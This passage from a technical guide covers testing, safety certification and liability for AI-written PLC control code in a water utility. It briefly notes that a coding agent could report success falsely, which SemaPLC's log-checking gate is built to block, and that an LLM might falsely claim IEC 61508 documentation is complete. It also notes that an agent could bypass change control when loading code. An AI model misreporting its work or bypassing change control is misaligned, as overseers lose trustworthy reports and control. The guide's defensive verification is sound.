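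The team can check how well the remaining tests catch faults by deliberately adding faults to the program, a technique called mutation testing. In *STMutants*, Kabir, Islam and Lou (2026) made 108 faulty versions of 11 ST programs, each with one small change such as `>` in place of `>=` or a missing `NOT`. Three LLMs wrote tests for the original programs. The tests from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each caught 93 of the faults, or 86 percent. The paper reports 94 percent for Gemini 2.5, but its results for the individual programs add up to 92 faults, or 85 percent.

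The tests did worse than these averages on one program, a 211-line sequencer in which a fault may take many scans to reach an output. GPT-5.2's tests caught five of the sequencer's ten faults, and the other two models' tests caught one each. The models also had the correct program when they wrote the tests, an advantage that a team with new, unproven code doesn't have. For long sequences, an engineer should work out the test cases by hand.

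### Simulation with a plant model

The inputs in a unit test do not depend on what the program does, so the test can miss faults in how the program controls a physical process. Suppose water in a treatment plant takes 100 seconds to travel from the chlorine dosing point to the sensor, and the program runs the pump whenever the reading is below target. The program passes a unit test with scripted readings. In a simulation that includes the pipe, the pump keeps running for 100 seconds after it has added enough chlorine and overdoses the water.

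If a plant model leaves out a pipe, simulation won't reveal a fault in how the program handles that pipe. Every simulator leaves something out. The simulator behind PLCWorld, from Kim and colleagues, reproduces device response times but not contact forces or the bending of parts, so a program could pass even though a real gripper would drop its workpiece. A water utility can check its model against flow and chlorine readings recorded at the plant. An integrator should make the same kind of check before using a model built by the AI assistant that wrote the program.

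Simulation is also the safest way to test how the program handles equipment faults. The tester can freeze the chlorine reading, stop the pump from responding to commands, jam the reset button or restart the PLC in the middle of a dose. AI-written code often fails under these conditions. The requirement has to state the safe response to each fault so that the tester can tell whether the program passed.

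### A real controller and a simulated plant

Up to this point the program has run on a PC, usually with a different compiler from the manufacturer's. Kim's team compared its own method of running ST with another PC-based method and got identical records in 5,552 of 5,570 cases and the same verdicts in every case. This suggests the simulator is reliable, but neither method uses a PLC manufacturer's compiler or hardware.

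For a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers load the program into a real PLC, with the same model and firmware version as the one in the plant, and connect its terminals to a computer that imitates the sensors and pumps. They can measure the longest scan, including under heavy network traffic, and find errors that depend on the controller's 16-bit arithmetic. They can also cut the power while `Fault` is set and see whether the pump stays off when power returns. The PLC runs in real time, so a ten-minute scenario takes ten minutes. The simulated flow switch behaves as its programmer expected, but the real one may not.

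### Acceptance tests and a trial without outputs

In a factory acceptance test, usually at the integrator's workshop, the utility's staff watch the integrator work through a written procedure and sign off each result. The site acceptance test repeats much of this in the plant. Electricians trigger each sensor, and operators confirm that the right pump or valve responds, which exposes faults such as reversed wiring on a flow switch. The first dosing run can use plain water instead of hypochlorite. Acceptance tests rarely cover more than a few dozen situations, though, and nobody will stage the most dangerous ones in a working plant.

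Late edits are a particular risk with a coding assistant. If a test fails on site, the engineer can ask for a correction and load it within minutes, so the PLC no longer holds the program that passed the earlier stages. Time pressure may also increase. Tu and colleagues quote a practitioner whose team wrote all the PLC code for an urgent order in one day and left commissioning until after a holiday. When coding takes only a day, commissioning is the obvious place for a manager to try to save more time.

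If the new program replaces an old one, the utility can first run it without letting it control anything. The new program reads the real sensors and writes its decisions to spare variables, while the old program continues to drive the pump. Engineers compare the two for several weeks and investigate each disagreement. The trial exposes the new program to noisy, drifting sensors, which no simulator imitates well. But the chlorine level responds only to the old program, so the trial cannot show whether the new one would keep it steady. Before installing the new program, someone should check that it does not write to any physical output.

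### How much a run of passes proves

Suppose the dosing program fails on a fraction p of demands, the occasions when it has to act, such as a loss of flow. The chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is less than 5 percent, a failure rate of p would make such a run of passes unlikely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 therefore gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For small p the solution is very close to

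p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

After 100 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. To show that it is below one in 1,000, the team needs about 3,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails and the team leaves the program unchanged, the team needs about 4,740 tests in total. If the team repairs the program, the count starts again from zero because the repaired program is a new program.

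Running 3,000 ten-minute tests on a real PLC takes 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous testing. If the flow stops twice a month, the plant itself would take 125 years to produce 3,000 real demands. Only simulation on a PC is fast enough for that many tests, and the resulting failure rate is for the simulated plant.

The formula also depends on assumptions that are easy to break:

- The tests must differ. A control program gives the same outputs for the same inputs and stored values, so running one test 3,000 times is equivalent to running it once.
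- The tests must occur in the same proportions as real demands. If somebody holds down the reset button in one loss of flow in 10,000, then 3,000 representative tests have only a 26 percent chance of including that case. Engineers should test it deliberately, but they can't count such hand-picked tests towards n.
- The tests must reach every state that the plant can reach. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days, and a test that starts from a fresh restart never gets there.
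- The expected results must be right. If the tester and the programmer both misread the requirement, all 3,000 tests pass.

Reliability estimates based on random inputs do not apply to an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately. A program that fails on one input in a billion is very reliable when inputs are random, but an attacker can make it fail by sending that input.

### Security tests

Security testing therefore needs its own step and methods. One method is fuzzing, which runs software on many unusual inputs to make it fail. *ICSQuartz* (Villa, Doumanidis and colleagues, 2025 NDSS security conference) describes a fuzzer for Structured Text. The fuzzer compiles the program for a PC and checks for illegal memory access. It keeps the program's stored values from scan to scan and resets them once new inputs no longer change anything. On 12 test programs whose flaws depended on several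 scans, ICSQuartz found all the flaws, while three other fuzzers missed seven.

The team also fuzzed OSCAT, a free library used on many makes of PLC. One function, which turns a month's number into its name, crashed after 24 seconds. It checked the language number's upper limit but not its lower one, so a negative number made it read memory outside its table. Ordinary tests would have used only valid language numbers and passed. The fuzzing also exposed a bug in the compiler the team used, which made some loops run once without checking their condition. Engineers should therefore reproduce each crash on a real PLC before blaming the program, and should not assume that a program that runs cleanly on a PC will do so on the PLC.

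ICSQuartz doesn't test the runtime, which Villa and colleagues leave mainly to manufacturers with access to its source code. Outsiders can use FieldFuzz, which fuzzes closed runtimes through their network connections, according to *PLC-BinX* (2026). Software that interprets industrial network messages also needs fuzzing, and some of its flaws don't cause a crash. *AFL-ICP* (2026), which uses the protocol's specification to guide its fuzzer, found one server that waits forever for the rest of an incomplete message and another that accepts data before the command that should start the transfer. A fuzzer detects only the failures that somebody has defined, so for the dosing program the integrator could have it treat "pump on without flow" as a crash.

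A vulnerability scanner identifies the software on a device and looks it up in lists of known flaws. It can find an outdated library in the PLC's web server, but not a flaw that an LLM introduced last month, because the lists don't include it. Some older controllers stop responding when a scanner probes them, so the utility should scan a spare unit or wait for a planned outage.

In a penetration test, a specialist tries to reach a goal, such as changing the chlorine set point from an office computer. Of these tests, it is the best at finding missing authority checks, which the benchmarks for AI-written control code do not test for. The result depends on the tester's skill and time, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that an attacker with more of both would also fail.

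### SemaPLC's delivery gate

Tu's team has automated part of the sequence. In SemaPLC, an AI agent writes the program, and separate software, the delivery gate, determines whether it is finished. The agent reviews the code against a checklist written by engineers, compiles it, loads a test copy into a running controller program, forces the inputs and compares the outputs with those required. The gate accepts a check only if the session's log confirms the result, so the agent cannot pass just by reporting success.

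The gate discards old results after every edit and allows the agent at most two repair attempts per check. If a check still fails, the gate reports the task as incomplete and lists what remains open. Before delivery, it checks that the file's hash matches that of the version that last compiled and that no test addresses remain in the file.

Tu and colleagues added the checks one at a time on their 65 project tasks, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how closely the outputs match those of a reference program.

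| Checks in use | Programs that compile | Output score | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1 | 34,000 |
| Checklist review | 70.8% | 30.3 | 60,000 |
| Review and compiler | 83.1% | 43.7 | 74,000 |
| Review, compiler and running the program | 84.6% | 54.1 | 129,000 |

Running the program barely changed the share of programs that compiled, but it raised the score by more than ten points and used many more tokens. Averaged over seven models, SemaPLC scored 52.2 and the best competing system scored 31.4. With GPT-5.5, the scores were 65.4 and 63.6, so a strong model gains much less from SemaPLC. The score excludes outputs whose names mark them as alarms or faults, which are among the most important in a plant.

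Chen's team rebuilt SemaPLC with GPT-4o and ran it on CycleBench. The gate accepted 75 programs, six of which failed the independent comparison, and it rejected half of the 138 correct final programs. On PLCWorld, Kim's version with GPT-5.5 almost never broke a safety rule in medium tasks, but in hard motion tasks it broke one in 85 percent of cases, against 73 percent for the model alone. Tu and colleagues themselves leave final acceptance to plant tests and commissioning by engineers.

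The gate's record-keeping is the part most worth copying. An integrator can require a log for every result, invalidate results after each edit and compare hashes without using an AI agent.

### Changes after commissioning

Once the plant is running, change control requires every change to have a written request, a reason, a list of the altered lines, test results, an approver who did not write the change, and a way to restore the previous version. An agent with permission to load code can bypass all of these requirements in seconds, and Kersting and Benndorf warn that an uncontrolled action by an LLM on hardware can damage equipment and stop production. In a working plant, only an authorised person should be able to load a program.

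What the team must test again depends on what changed:

| Change | Minimum to repeat |
|---|---|
| New LLM or new version of it, same control code | Nothing on the PLC, but a set of sample tasks before anyone uses the model for new code |
| Any edit to the control code | Static analysis, proofs, all unit tests and simulations, then hardware and site tests of the affected functions |
| New compiler or PLC firmware | Hardware-in-the-loop tests, including scan time and restart |
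| Replacement pump, valve or sensor | Simulation with its response time, and a site test of that loop |

A new model version does not affect a program already in the PLC, but it may rewrite more than the old version did when an engineer asks for a small correction. Even an edit that looks local calls for rerunning all the unit tests, which takes almost no effort.

### Fast patches and unreviewed ones

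*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an August advisory from the US National Security Agency and four other agencies, warns that attackers are using AI-generated scripts against Siemens PLCs, which leaves owners less time to patch known flaws.

Drafting a fix faster has limited benefit, because drafting is often a small part of the delay. Villa's team reported the OSCAT flaw on 10 April 2024, and the fix appeared on 9 October. Adding the missing check on the language number takes only a line or two of code, so testing, coordination and distribution probably took most of the six months. AI can shorten some of this work by writing regression tests or finding other functions with the same flaw.

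Skipping the review would save more time, but it could also cause more harm. When Chen and colleagues allowed the rebuilt SemaPLC a second round of repairs, the second round fixed three programs and broke three others. A patch that closes a security hole in the dosing program but disables the flow interlock leaves the public worse off. The NSA advisory calls for applying critical patches as soon as possible, but testing every update in a development environment first.

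The utility can reduce its exposure the same day, for example by disconnecting the PLC from the internet and turning off an unneeded web server, which gives it time to test the patch properly. It also helps to decide in advance who may approve an emergency change at night, which automatic tests must pass first, and how soon the remaining tests must follow. If the tests are ready to run, regression testing takes hours instead of weeks.

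### Checking what is running, and going back

Engineering software can usually compare the program in the PLC with the saved project. NSA recommends looking for differences between them, checking firmware against a trusted reference copy and investigating configuration changes that have no work order. Regular comparison also catches mistakes, such as a fix that an engineer made in the PLC but never saved to the project file, or an input that somebody forced to a fixed value during commissioning and forgot to release. Set points change legitimately, so the comparison should treat them separately from the logic.

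A compromised computer can falsify the comparison. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges, hid its changes from the Siemens engineering software that read the program back. The utility should therefore run some comparisons on a computer that nobody uses for daily work, and record hashes of both the source and the compiled program.

To roll back a change, the utility needs the old ST file along with the compiled program, hardware configuration, firmware and compiler versions, and set points that belonged to that version. An older program may arrange its stored values differently and lose the record of a fault, and older firmware may bring back a flaw that attackers already know. The team should rehearse the rollback on the test PLC before it loads the new version, and should put the pump in a safe state before loading either version in the plant.

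### Running the plant by hand

Sometimes neither version can be trusted, and operators have to run the plant manually while engineers investigate. CISA and its partner agencies warn that reliance on AI can cause operators to lose the skills this requires. Their warning is about AI used in plant operations, but engineers who approve control code for years without writing any could lose their skills in the same way. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that many power plants and water utilities are already losing skilled workers to retirement. In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report from November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition calls for operational resilience to become a central aim of US policy on AI security.

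To run the dosing pump manually, the operator first calculates the dosing rate. If 100 cubic metres of water pass each hour and the target is 0.5 grams of chlorine per cubic metre, the water needs 50 grams an hour. A hypochlorite solution with 125 grams of chlorine per litre supplies that at 0.4 litres an hour. The operator sets this rate at the pump's own control panel and measures the chlorine with a hand-held kit. The panel has to work with the PLC switched off, so it also bypasses the program's flow interlock, and the operator has to watch the flow. Staff should practise this at least once a year, on a day when the PLC is working and can take over again.

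## Code that performs a safety function

When the hypochlorite tank in the water works is nearly full, the high-level trip closes the filling valve. This would be a safety function under IEC 61508, meaning a function intended to reach or maintain a safe state for a specific hazardous event. The event here is an overflow during a delivery, and the safe state is a closed valve. The level sensor, the safety controller with its program, and the valve must all work for the function to succeed.

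IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. An integrator who programs a trip on a certified safety controller normally works to IEC 61511. The maker of the controller works to IEC 61508, as does anyone who writes a trip in a general-purpose language such as C.

### How dependable the trip has to be

Suppose the ordinary control program stops each delivery when the tank is 80 percent full. Without the trip, faults in that program, its sensor or its valve would make the tank overflow once in five years. If the utility tolerates one overflow in 1,000 years, the trip may fail at most once in every 200 times it has to act, a probability of 0.005. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs):

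| SIL | Chance of failing when needed (demands at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (more frequent or continuous demands) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The trip therefore needs SIL 2. A draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), sets the lowest failure target for any single safety system at the bottom of the SIL 4 bands, on the grounds that relatively complex systems cannot currently do better.

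### Why the program has no failure rate

An engineer can calculate whether the trip's hardware meets the target. If a part develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of λ per hour and staff test it every T hours, its average chance of failing when needed is about λT/2. With yearly tests (T = 8,760), a valve with a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁷ per hour contributes 0.0026, a sensor with half that rate 0.0013, and the controller perhaps 0.00004. The total is about 0.004, which is within the target.

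The calculation has no term for the program, because code doesn't wear out. If the program mistakes a dead sensor's zero reading for an empty tank, it will fail every time the sensor dies during a delivery. IEC 61508 calls this a systematic failure, one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, a procedure or something similar can remove. A second controller running the same program would fail at the same moment, so this redundancy doesn't help.

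According to the IEC draft, nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. Instead, IEC 61508 prescribes software development methods and lets a team claim the target failure rate if it has met all the requirements. The methods depend on the SIL. For example, the standard highly recommends restricting programmers to a safer subset of the language at SIL 3 and 4, but not at SIL 1 and 2 (EL-Sayed, 2024, *IEC 61508*, slides from the certification company UL Solutions).

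How independent the assessors must be also depends on the SIL. An independent person may do the assessment at SIL 1. SIL 2 requires an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. Where there is a choice, new or complex technology is a reason to choose the more independent assessor, and this seems to apply to a team's first safety project with a coding assistant.

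*Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists 16 of the properties that these methods should give the software, including correctness, simplicity, predictability, repeatability and a defined configuration. More than 200 requirements contribute to them. Analog Devices asks whether evidence for these properties can still exist if an AI generates the software, and leaves the question open. Some of the properties, such as simplicity, are visible in the finished code, but others depend on records of how the team produced it.

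Software with a long operating history is an exception to the rule against assigning failure rates to software. The 3/n rule for tests also works for operating hours, so EL-Sayed accepts 3 million hours without a failure as enough to claim at most one failure per million hours. Accumulating those hours would take about 340 years with one controller, or four months with 1,000. A supplier might collect such evidence for its product code, but the integrator's trip logic runs in only one plant.

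### Which class of tool is a coding assistant?

The current edition of IEC 61508 (2010) sorts development tools into three classes by the damage their errors can do. The table gives EL-Sayed's examples of each class and adds a corresponding use of a coding assistant.

| Class | Effect of an error in the tool | Conventional example | Use of a coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the executable code | Text editor | Finding a passage in the project's documents |
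| T2 | The tool may miss a fault but cannot create one | Static analyser | Reviewing the trip's code or writing its tests |
| T3 | The tool may put a fault into the executable code | Compiler | Writing the trip's code |

A tool's class depends on how the engineer uses it, so the same product can fall into more than one class. Siemens's engineering agent is T3 when it writes code and T2 when it writes test logic. Rockwell's assistant, which may explain safety code but not change it, becomes a T2 tool if a reviewer relies on its explanations to find faults.

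For a T3 tool, IEC 61508 requires evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. The team must record how it validated the tool and which version it used, and must qualify each new version. The definition of a programming language determines what a compiled program must do, so a compiler maker can supply this evidence by running thousands of sample programs and checking the results.

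An LLM has no comparable specification that determines the one correct output for "close the valve when the tank is nearly full". Pinning the model version and turning off random sampling would make its answers repeatable, but a small change in the prompt's wording could still produce a different program. A record of past use would not help much either, because even GPT-5.5 got about one in six CycleBench tasks wrong.

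Peter Ladkin, who leads the IEC project team on mathematical methods for safety software, gives the most direct refusal. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) gave "no" as the quick answer to whether code developed by an LLM can satisfy IEC 61508, the aviation standard DO-178C or the car standard ISO 26262. IEC 61508 has more than 50 documentation requirements for software. Ladkin expects that an LLM might falsely report having met them all, and that no human would believe it.

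This objection is strongest when the LLM writes both the code and its documentation. An engineer could have it write the trip logic and then a matching design document. The file would be complete, but nobody would have reviewed the design before the code existed.

### Treating the code as an untrusted draft

An engineer can instead argue that the trip is correct because people checked it in full, whatever the quality of the tool. IEC 61508 already accepts code from fallible human programmers on this basis. The assistant would still be a T3 tool because its output ends up in the controller. But where evidence of a T3 tool's conformity is missing, the 2010 edition accepts effective measures to control the failures that the tool's faults could cause.

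For car software, ISO 26262 gives each development tool a confidence level based on whether its errors could matter and how likely the team is to catch them. According to Validas, a German tool-qualification company, a tool at the lowest level needs no qualification, but the team must then check everything it produces. Two proposals for using AI in safety-critical software come from companies that sell the checks they recommend. *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (2025), by Oscar Slotosch, a founder of Validas, describes AI tools for designing, coding, testing and reviewing car software, with conventional checks such as static analysis and code coverage on their output. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* combines AI-written code with formal proof in SPARK, a programming language designed for such proof.

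Checking everything is difficult. Static analysis and human review both miss faults, and code coverage measures which lines the tests ran, not whether the results were right. Validas itself warns that checking all of a tool's output by hand can cost more than qualifying the tool. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper from the engineering society SAE, finds LLMs attractive for almost every task in safety engineering but cautions that their output may not meet the field's strict quality requirements.

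The size of the program makes a great difference. Here is the whole trip in ST:

```
IF Level >= 90.0 OR NOT SensorOK THEN Trip := TRUE; END_IF;
IF Reset AND SensorOK AND Level < 85.0 THEN Trip := FALSE; END_IF;
FillValve := NOT Trip;
```

The valve needs power to stay open, so it also closes in a power cut. The code distinguishes three ranges for the level: below 85 percent, from 85 to just under 90, and 90 or above. With two states each for the sensor, the reset button and the stored `Trip`, that makes 24 cases. The valve must be closed in the 16 cases where the sensor has failed or the level is at 90 percent or above, and it is. Of the other eight cases, the valve is open in five and stays closed in three because of an earlier trip. An engineer can check all 24 cases on one sheet of paper, then test the sensor, the valve and a restart after a power cut.

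The argument for using an untrusted draft is convincing for a trip this small, but the assistant saves almost no work, because typing three lines is a small part of the job. It could save much more on a program of several thousand lines, such as the one that supervises the burners of a power station boiler. But the team cannot list every case for a program that size, and Ladkin's objection becomes hard to answer.

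IEC 61511 leaves even less for an LLM to do. Germinario, Fernández and Blanco explain in *Towards Automatic Generation of Fail-Safe PLC Code Compliant with Functional Safety Standards*, a CERN paper, that safety programs should use a language with few operations and data types, such as ladder or function block diagrams. The specification should define the logic precisely enough that each part corresponds to one part of the code. Writing the code is then translation, which conventional software can do with the same result every time.

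No certification body appears to have published a certificate for an LLM coding assistant, or a formal refusal of one, in 2025 or 2026. They do certify tools that check code. In August 2026, Qt Group announced that the German inspection organisation TÜV had certified Coco, Qt's code coverage tool, for verifying software up to SIL 4. A team that generates code with an LLM could rely on such a certificate, but only for measuring coverage.

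### The third edition of IEC 61508

The 2010 edition applies until the third edition replaces it. IEC (2026) lists the software part as still in development after its final vote closed on 13 November 2026, and votes on three other main parts closed the same day. The 61508 Association, a British industry group, expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The new edition has an annex of requirements for development tools. EL-Sayed described a draft of its scheme in 2024, and the 2025 draft keeps the same structure. The team first determines whether the tool can introduce errors, only miss them, or do no more harm than human mistakes would anyway. It then considers how serious an error would be, on a scale from 1 to 4, and how well its own checks would detect one. The result is the level of confidence the team needs in the tool. For a code generator, the levels in the 2024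 draft were:

| Seriousness of an error | Checks detect errors in the tool's own output | Checks detect errors only in something derived from the output | No such checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Level 1 mainly calls for user documentation and a plan for using the tool. At level 2 the team also needs to assess the tool in its own environment, control its configuration and show a history of use. Level 3 adds evidence of how the maker specified and verified the tool, and level 4 adds evidence about its architecture and module testing.

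If the published annex keeps this table, it will largely support treating an assistant's code as an untrusted draft. For a trip at seriousness 2, a team that reliably finds errors in the code would need no confidence in the assistant. Without such checks, the team would need level 2 confidence even for this modest trip, and a model that changes every few months has little history of use to support that. Level 4 would require design and module-test evidence, which exists for compilers but hardly makes sense for a neural network.

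Under the table, a team gets credit for checks that detect errors, so it would have to show that its review finds the kinds of mistake LLMs make. IEC's draft definitions distinguish direct verification of a tool's output, which uses no other software tool, from indirect verification, which does. If the published detection grades follow this distinction, a person reading the code could count for more than a model checker that proves it correct. That would be odd for programs with more cases than a person can read through.

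### AI inside the function and AI that helped to write it

Most work on AI and functional safety concerns a different case, in which a trained model is part of the safety function, such as a camera and neural network that stop a machine when they recognise a person nearby. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults in a running system at SIL 2 and above. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, describes a gap between how engineers build such models and what safety standards recommend. The joint guidance's warning against using LLMs for safety decisions also concerns this case.

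ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, covers both situations. Its text is available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts uses of AI into levels:

| Usage level | Where the AI is |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 | In the safety system, with (A1) or without (A2) automated decisions by the AI function |
| B1, B2 | Only in development, where the resulting function can (B1) or cannot (B2) make automated decisions |
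| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so well that it has no effect on it |

An assistant that writes the trip code is at level B1, because the finished trip closes the valve without human approval. Validas instead distinguishes B1 from B2 by whether the AI's work enters the product or only helps an engineer, but it also places code at B1.

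The report combines these levels with three classes of AI technology. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods for class III were known when the report appeared. An assessor who put LLMs in class III would find no accepted route for them at level B1. But the trip is ordinary code, which existing standards cover, and the report does not specify whether the assessor should classify the LLM or the trip code. As a technical report, it contains no requirements that a product could pass or fail.

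A successor, ISO/IEC 22440, will have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Belliardi listed all three as in progress in May 2026. The comment period on the examples had closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Ladkin says the project sets out how engineers may use a neural network inside a protective shell in critical systems, so it may add little on code that an LLM writes during development.

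The third edition of IEC 61508 uses the same three technology classes. The draft scope of part 1, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, covers class I on its own and class II together with the additional requirements of 22440. The draft of part 3, BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, also mentions class III, so the two drafts are not quite consistent. According to Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), the new edition makes some provision for non-deterministic algorithms without going into detail. The annex on tools is likely to matter more for an assistant that writes code at design time.

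### What a proof can establish

A mathematical proof provides evidence about the trip code itself, whether a person or an AI wrote it. In 2024, IEC published a technical specification on such proofs, IEC TS 61508-3-2, and the third edition of IEC 61508 refers to it. The specification's title limits it to "exact properties of software and its documentation". An exact property either holds or does not, unlike a statistical statement such as a failure rate.

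For the trip, a team could prove that the valve output is off at the end of every scan in which the level is at least 90 percent. The team could also prove that the specification, as distinct from the code, never requires the valve to be open and closed at once.

The proof would not reduce the 0.004 calculated for the hardware or turn SIL 2 hardware into SIL 3. It also cannot show that 90 percent is the right limit. If the sensor sits too low in the tank, or the delivery hose still holds 300 litres when the valve closes, the tank may overflow even with a proven program. The rest of the safety lifecycle, from hazard analysis to the on-site test, is therefore still necessary.

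### Aviation and railways

Aviation has the clearest rule on when a tool needs evidence. Under DO-178C, a team must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. The companion standard DO-330 defines five qualification levels. Level 1 applies to a tool that generates the most critical flight software without such verification, and its requirements are close to those for the flight software itself. Level 5 applies to tools that can fail to detect an error but cannot introduce one.

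An aircraft maker could use code drafted by an LLM without qualifying the LLM if the maker carried out every prescribed review, analysis and test. These include tracing each requirement to code and all code back to a requirement, which suits LLM output well because a model may add functions that nobody requested. Skipping any check because the model is considered reliable would require qualifying the model, which is not feasible for today's LLMs.

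European railways use the tool classes T1 to T3, with duties similar to those in IEC 61508. The current software standard, EN 50716, replaced EN 50128 in 2023. EL-Sayed notes that EN 50128 also gives credit for built-in ways of detecting tool errors, such as redundant code. A railway supplier might generate a program with two independent tools and compare the outputs of the two versions at run time. Two LLMs would give weaker protection than two conventional generators with separate designs, because both models may make the same error in interpreting a sentence in the requirement.

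### Keeping the trip separate

The utility can avoid most of this argument by keeping AI-written code out of the trip. The trip must then be an independent protection layer, a safeguard that works whatever goes wrong in the other layers. It already has its own sensor, controller and valve, but the ordinary PLC must also be unable to write to it. Its program should be small enough for a person to check every case. The integrator can then use an assistant for the ordinary filling control, because the trip will still close the valve if that code fails.

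Under IEC 61508, the utility can treat the ordinary control system as outside the standard only if it assumes that the system fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The utility's assumption of one failure in five years meets this condition.

Separating the trip from the AI-written filling program does not limit how often the program fails. If it fails once a year instead of the assumed once in five years, the trip has to act five times as often. With the same hardware, the tank would overflow about once in 250 years, four times as often as the utility accepts. TR 5469 gives a similar example at level C, where AI outside the safety function changes how often the function has to act. The utility should record each time the trip closes the valve and compare the count with the number it assumed.

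Separate equipment can still have the same mistakes. If the utility's drawing gives the wrong tank height, both programs will convert the sensor signal to the wrong percentage. If one engineering computer holds both projects, an agent on it could also change the trip along with the filling program. Many safety controllers have a key switch that blocks program changes, and the key should be out of the switch except during authorised work.

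Attackers may target the safety controller itself. In 2017 the Triton malware reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant, and the attack was discovered after some of them shut the plant down. According to IEC, the third edition of IEC 61508 will require engineers to consider malicious action in the hazard analysis but leave most protective measures to other standards, such as IEC 62443. A small, separate trip system gives an intruder fewer ways in, but it needs the same access and change control as the rest of the plant.

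The trip also protects against only one hazard. A wrong chlorine dose would not raise the level in the hypochlorite tank, so the trip would not activate. The utility can add an independent chlorine sensor that stops the pump when the concentration is too high. Too little chlorine is harder to guard against, because stopping the pump makes it worse. The utility needs either a standby pump with its own controls or a way to shut off the supply before untreated water reaches customers.

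## Who is liable when AI-written code causes harm

Suppose the utility never installed the independent chlorine sensor. In January 2027 the integrator hands over the dosing logic, which an assistant drafted and one of the integrator's engineers approved. This is the version in which a held-down reset button keeps clearing the `Fault` flag. One night the water stops flowing while the button is stuck. The downstream chlorine sensor keeps reading low because no treated water reaches it, so the pump adds hypochlorite to the same standing water until morning. Sixty people drink the first water of the day and fall ill. The utility shuts off the supply for a week while it flushes the pipes.

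Suppose the sixty people's claims total €300,000, and lost sales, water tankers and cleaning cost the utility another €900,000. The integrator charged €80,000 for the program and pays €2,400 a year for the assistant.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers some of these losses. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, private data, and property that they don't use exclusively for work.

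| Loss | Who suffers it | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical treatment and lost wages | People who fell ill | Yes |
| Fish that die in a home aquarium | A household | Yes |
| Bottled water | Households where nobody fell ill | No |
| A week's takings | A café | No |
| Lost sales, tankers and cleaning | The utility | No |

The cost of the bottled water and the café's lost takings are pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or damage to property. The directive leaves such losses to other law. If a health insurer paid for the treatment and national law transfers the patient's claim to it, the insurer can sue in the patient's place.

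### The utility made the water

The patients can most easily sue the utility, because it produces the drinking water and water is a product under the directive. Water with a harmful dose of chlorine lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The patients don't need to mention the program or the LLM. The utility cannot reduce what it owes them by blaming the integrator, because a third party's mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

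The program's age also hardly matters to this claim, because the directive applies to products that a company places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected that date from 9 December. Water that the utility supplies in 2027 is a new product even if the program that dosed it has been running since 2020.

### Is one plant's program a product?

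The patients may also want to sue the integrator, especially if the utility can't pay. They can do so only if the dosing program itself is a product.

The directive lists software as a product and can apply even if a manufacturer sells only one copy. Supplying a program for use in the course of business is enough to place it on the market. If the utility's own engineers had written the program, the utility would also be a manufacturer, because the definition includes those who make a product for their own use and the directive covers products that go straight into service. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, exempts code for a company's own use.

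The integrator could object that it sold engineering work, and services as such are outside the directive. It could also cite the preamble, which treats "the mere source code of software" as information, like the text of an e-book. Neither objection seems likely to succeed if the integrator loaded a compiled program into the PLC, since the patients' complaint is about what the program did when it ran. The source code objection is also weaker because the directive counts files that control drills and lathes as products when they contain the information needed to make an object, and many of those files are plain text too. An integrator that delivered only source code for the utility to adapt and compile would have a better argument.

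The explanatory notes to the German bill, in the Bundestag papers, leave software undefined so that the law stays open to new technology. In another Bundestag paper, the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, proposes stating that installation, maintenance and repair do not normally make a company a manufacturer. Such a clause would protect an electrician who connects a pump, but it would give less protection to an integrator that wrote new control logic.

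A program written for a single plant is therefore probably a product, but no court has yet applied the directive to such a program. If the integrator is liable, it is jointly liable with the utility, so each patient can claim the full amount from either.

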